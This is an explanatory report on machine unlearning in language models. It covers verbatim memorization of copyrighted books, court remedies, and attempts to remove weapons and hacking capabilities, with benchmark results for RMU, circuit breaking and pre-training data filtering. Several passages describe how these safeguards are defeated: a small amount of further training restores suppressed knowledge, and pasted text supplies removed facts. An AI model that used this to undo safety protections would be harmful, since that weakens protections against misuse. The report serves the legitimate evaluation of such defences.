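A product of 50 such numbers is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p would be about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts on average. To check that this threshold did not pick up lucky guesses, they tested books published after the Llama models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in those books came close to it.

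Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books, but there were exceptions. Passages extracted from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* at the 0.1% probability threshold and 43% at a 50% threshold. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books, coverage at the 50% threshold was 0.12%. An average across Books3 would hide this difference, since the same model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages in the collection. When the researchers gave the model only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and had it continue from its own output, it produced a nearly exact copy of the entire book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

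The result surprised the researchers. Mark Lemley, who co-wrote both this study and the unlearning paper, said in Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* that they had expected something like one or two percent.

This matters for unlearning because it suggests that a model can itself be a copy of a book, regardless of what its filters block. Cooper and colleagues think that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, although courts have so far not been receptive to such arguments and fair use might still protect the model. If they are right, suppressing the text in a chatbot's answers would leave the copy in place. The problem is greatest for open-weight models, because publishing the model would mean distributing the book. Meta could not undo that distribution by unlearning the book now, because others have already downloaded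 the model, at a conservative guess a million times.

Suppression may not last either. AI companies have assured courts that their safeguards stop models from reciting books, but *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, reports that further training made models recite them again.

Deleting a book from the training data would probably keep a model from memorizing most of its text, but not passages that circulate elsewhere. Models from several companies had memorized the same parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations found across the internet. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still complete a Barack Obama speech that Ta-Nehisi Coates quotes in *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The study also gives some support to preventing memorization in the first place. Models of similar size memorized very different amounts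 of the same book, and developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicate texts before training.

### What courts have ordered, and what they might accept

As of December 2026, no court or data protection authority appears to have ordered a developer to unlearn data from a generative model, or to have accepted unlearning as sufficient. *Machine Unlearning*, a commentary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, noted that the remedy had not yet appeared in legal opinions. The firm's Su Li returned to the question after a federal judge denied music publishers a preliminary injunction in *Concord v. Anthropic* in March 2025. In *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, Li blames the lack of clear, manageable terms for such an order, not technical infeasibility. But the two obstacles are related, because an order has to specify what the developer must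 remove, and nobody knows how to specify anything broader than a list of files.

Courts and litigants have found other remedies. Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion and has to delete the pirated datasets, according to Tech Law Forum. Deleting those files does not change any model already trained on them, and Tech Law Forum warns of remedies that comply in form but achieve little. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes a July 2026 finding by a federal magistrate judge in California that a former employee and his new company had violated an order against using AI tools built with his old employer's information. Banning use of the tools avoids the question of what they had learned.

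The more drastic remedy is to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy Facebook users' data and the algorithms derived from it. Copyright law also allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include a model that has memorized books. Unlearning is attractive partly because it could be a milder remedy. *Forget Me Not?* (2026), a law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, proposes that regulators match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning to deletion of the model. It treats unlearning as a partial remedy, to be used alongside outside oversight and limits on data collection.

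One objection to De Sa and co-authors' whole approach is that the law rarely requires perfection, so it may not matter much that unlearning cannot guarantee anything. *Google v CNIL* supports this objection, since the court accepted measures that seriously discourage a search. The GDPR supports it less than its phrase "reasonable steps" suggests. The Data Protection Commission explains the phrase as taking account of available technology and cost, but it concerns telling other organizations about a request for erasure and does not weaken the duty to erase.

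The paper largely accepts the objection. Cooper and colleagues propose that judges and regulators ask for "reasonable best efforts". A developer might have to remove specific data and suppress related outputs, and would then not face massive fines if the model still produced something close to the original. This standard is more practical than a guarantee that nobody can give, and it would allow a small developer to do less than a large one. But it is a proposal about how to apply the law, and US copyright law already provides for statutory damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work.

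The paper does not say how a regulator should decide which efforts are good enough, and the decision could depend on the test. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, SimNPO scored 0.999 on the standard measure. A regulator who relied on that measure would have approved it, but one who also had people persistently rephrase their questions would probably have rejected it.

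## Unlearning as a way to remove dangerous capabilities

Privacy and copyright disputes concern particular data, such as one person's records or one publisher's books. In AI safety, people have hoped that unlearning could remove dangerous capabilities from a model. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, written by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, says that unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities". Its examples are capabilities that could help malicious users make explosives, biological weapons or chemical weapons, or carry out cyberattacks.

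Policymakers call a model dual-use when people can use the same abilities for good or harm. A US executive order, since rescinded, described the main fear as a model making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or use weapons of mass destruction. Cooper and colleagues quote the order in their unlearning paper and argue that unlearning cannot provide the protection people want from it.

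### What the usual test measures

Researchers usually use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, to test whether an unlearning method has removed a dangerous capability. Nathaniel Li and colleagues released it in 2024. It has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and a smaller set on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. One asks which viral vector (a virus that carries genes into cells) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. Researchers test a model before and after unlearning, and treat the drop in the score as a measure of how much hazardous knowledge the model has lost.

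Cooper and colleagues think WMDP measures too little. They accept that a fixed set of answers makes evaluation manageable, since nobody yet knows how to score open-ended answers reliably. But someone who wants to make a weapon can tell the model what they already know and ask it to reason from there, and WMDP does not test for that.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the benchmark's biology questions. They set aside 405 of those questions because three other language models could pick the right answer without seeing the question. A score well above the 25% expected from guessing may therefore reflect test-taking tricks as well as knowledge.

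### Chemistry lessons and missing pieces

A developer can delete the molecular structure of the smallpox virus from a training dataset, and few users would miss it. But people can put together many dangerous things from information that is innocent or has important legitimate uses. Cooper and colleagues give the example of high school chemistry, since someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from the full curriculum. If a developer deletes only those formulas, the model may still derive them from the rest. Deleting all of high school chemistry would probably prevent that, but the model could then no longer help with chemistry homework. Cooper and colleagues offer no principle for deciding how much to delete, and they doubt that an obvious one exists.

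Users can also provide the removed information themselves, just as a user can describe a tiger to a model that has unlearned tigers. Someone who found a recipe elsewhere could paste it into the prompt and ask the model to explain the difficult steps.

How dangerous an answer is also depends on who reads it. A detail of a chemical reaction that is harmless by itself might help a student write an essay, but it might also be the last thing a chemist needs to make a weapon. Cooper and colleagues add the case of a model that suggests molecules for new drugs. The model is meant to reduce the expertise that drug discovery requires, and nobody can tell from its output alone whether a molecule is safe to swallow, because that takes laboratory experiments and human trials.

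One could object that the chemist might have found the missing detail with a search engine. The authors mention this but set it aside, because they are discussing what unlearning can do, not how dangerous today's models are. If the model adds nothing to a web search, its answer does little harm, but there was also little reason to make it unlearn the detail.

A more serious problem for their argument is that the executive order was about non-experts, who are the least able to supply missing knowledge in a prompt or even notice what is missing. The examples show that unlearning cannot stop everyone, but it might still stop many of the people policymakers worry about most.

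### A computer that does everything but one thing

Cooper and colleagues connect the problem to an older one that the computer scientist Ed Felten called the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer", the belief that one can build a computer that does everything except some forbidden thing. People can adapt a PC to almost any task, which makes it useful but also means there is no simple, reliable way to stop anyone from ever using one to infringe copyright. Cooper and colleagues give a toaster as an example of a machine that cannot design a bioweapon but can do little besides make toast. They warn policymakers against expecting unlearning to produce a model that can do "everything but X".

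The comparison works well for skills that overlap with useful ones and for prompts, which steer a model somewhat as programs steer a computer, but less well for obscure facts. A model that was not trained on a fact and cannot derive it will not state it unless somebody provides it or the model guesses correctly. A model that lacks a few thousand facts about dangerous viruses but is otherwise normal does not seem impossible in the way Felten's computer does.

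This matters most for open-weight models. Companies that build products on one can add their own filters, but someone who downloads it to misuse it will not. The developer therefore has to build any protection into the model's parameters, which that person can also change.

### Scores that fall and come back

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested twelve unlearning methods on downloadable models. One method was RMU, which was published with the WMDP benchmark. RMU trains a model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal signals while ordinary text produces much the same signals as before. To check for side effects, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to virology. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models.

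| Model | Test | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP biology | 69.8 | 32.9 |
| | WMDP computer security | 44.2 | 25.9 |
| | MMLU | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | WMDP biology | 64.5 | 27.4 |
| | WMDP computer security | 44.6 | 25.5 |
| | MMLU | 60.2 | 51.1 |

RMU looks successful on Llama, where it removed most of the hazardous knowledge and lowered the general knowledge score by only two points. Zephyr's score fell by nine. But Llama's losses were uneven across subjects. On the MMLU questions about computer security, which cover legitimate knowledge, Llama got 58 out of 100 right after RMU, compared with 79 to 82 after three other methods that barely changed the model. Its college biology score hardly fell.

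The researchers then gave the models a fixed amount of further training. Llama's biology score returned to 69.4% and its security score to 44.1%, both within half a point of their original values. Zephyr's average over the two subjects, which had fallen by 28.1 points, rose by 27.8. As with the invented authors in the Massachusetts and Microsoft experiment, a low score did not mean the knowledge was gone.

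Three methods seemed to hold up on Llama, with the model regaining little more than one point at most. But they had reduced its MMLU score to between 24% and 27%, which is about what guessing would give. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, RMU did not lower the biology score, which was 81.5% before unlearning and 83.0% after, though other settings might have worked better.

In principle, Llama might have learned the material from scratch during the further training instead of recovering what it already had. Testing that explanation requires a model that never learned the material.

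### Leaving the material out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, built such models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and removed documents related to biological weapons before training the others.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list that included words such as "pathogen". A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, then cleared the harmless documents among those flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

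In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, removing 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. When they used the second stage in the final phase, it cleared almost half of the flagged documents. The strict filter had therefore discarded much text that a closer reading would have kept, as one would expect from the chemistry example. Even so, the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

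The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that presents each answer separately, so that a model cannot compare the options. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards applied after training could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles internal signals much as RMU does, and it wore off quickly even when the further training was unrelated to biology. A company that adapts a protected model to its own business could therefore remove the protection accidentally.

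The filtered models learned slowly, which suggests that most of what came back after RMU had been in the model all along. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different models and different further training.

Cooper and colleagues would classify the method O'Brien and colleagues tested as removal, and RMU and circuit breaking as suppression. The experiment supports that distinction. It also shows that removal can achieve more for safety than the chemistry example suggests, because a fairly crude boundary was enough to keep a model from learning a specialized subject. But O'Brien and colleagues did not solve the problem of where to draw the boundary. They adopted WMDP's definition of hazardous knowledge and acknowledge that real developers would face gray areas. Their questions mostly test whether a model can recall particular facts, so the results provide little evidence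 about whether it could work out something dangerous from ordinary science.

The filtered models also failed in the way Cooper and colleagues would expect, answering biology questions well when given the relevant text. The researchers had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models with and without the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. They also see a use for this weakness, since a company that hosts a filtered model could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for vetted researchers only.

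They don't consider 10,000 steps many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred could run more. They expect good training material to be harder to get than extra steps, and note that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Their models were small and less capable than others of the same size. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text, where other researchers have had mixed results.

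### When the dangerous skill is also the useful one

Hacking is a harder case than virology, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether one wants to exploit it or fix it. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5%. Kimi K3, the previous model, had solved 33.3%.

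Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points on the old one. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. One likely reason they didn't reduce it more is that the model is also very good at programming, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. Another is that the cuts may have come too late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model shares a base with K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot could keep new hacking material out, but the model would still have whatever K3 had learned earlier.

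Kimi K3 was also a strong model to start with. It outperformed GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest hacking abilities as of June 2026, in tests by the US standards institute NIST.

### Whether a partial reduction is worth having

Moonshot's cut lowered the share of tasks the model could solve from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share it could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%. If an attack required five such tasks in a row, and success on each were independent, the chance of completing it would fall from 61% to 35%. But an attacker who doesn't care which company to break into can skip the tasks that fail and try another company.

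The benefit also depends on what other models people can download. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The cut met that aim, because DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the released Kimi but lower than the version without cuts. But an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead, so a reduction by one developer does much more good if the others make it too.

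Cooper and colleagues do not oppose partial reductions. They want policymakers to treat unlearning as one tool alongside usage policies and restrictive licenses. This seems right for a model that a company hosts itself. A method that stops some misuse is worth having if its side effects are tolerable, because the company can add filters, control who retrains the model and repair what fails.

For open-weight models, the risk is that someone will publish a model they would otherwise have withheld because it scored low on a test. After RMU, Llama scored not far above guessing on hazardous biology, and a regulator might well have accepted that as evidence of safety, although further training restored almost all of the lost performance. That mistake could not have been corrected after release because, as Bengio and colleagues warned in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*,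 there is no way to withdraw every copy of a model once the public can download it. Filtering the data before training gives a regulator better grounds for confidence, at least for specialized facts that few legitimate users need. For hacking, where defenders need the same skills as attackers, even filtering reduced the capability only modestly.
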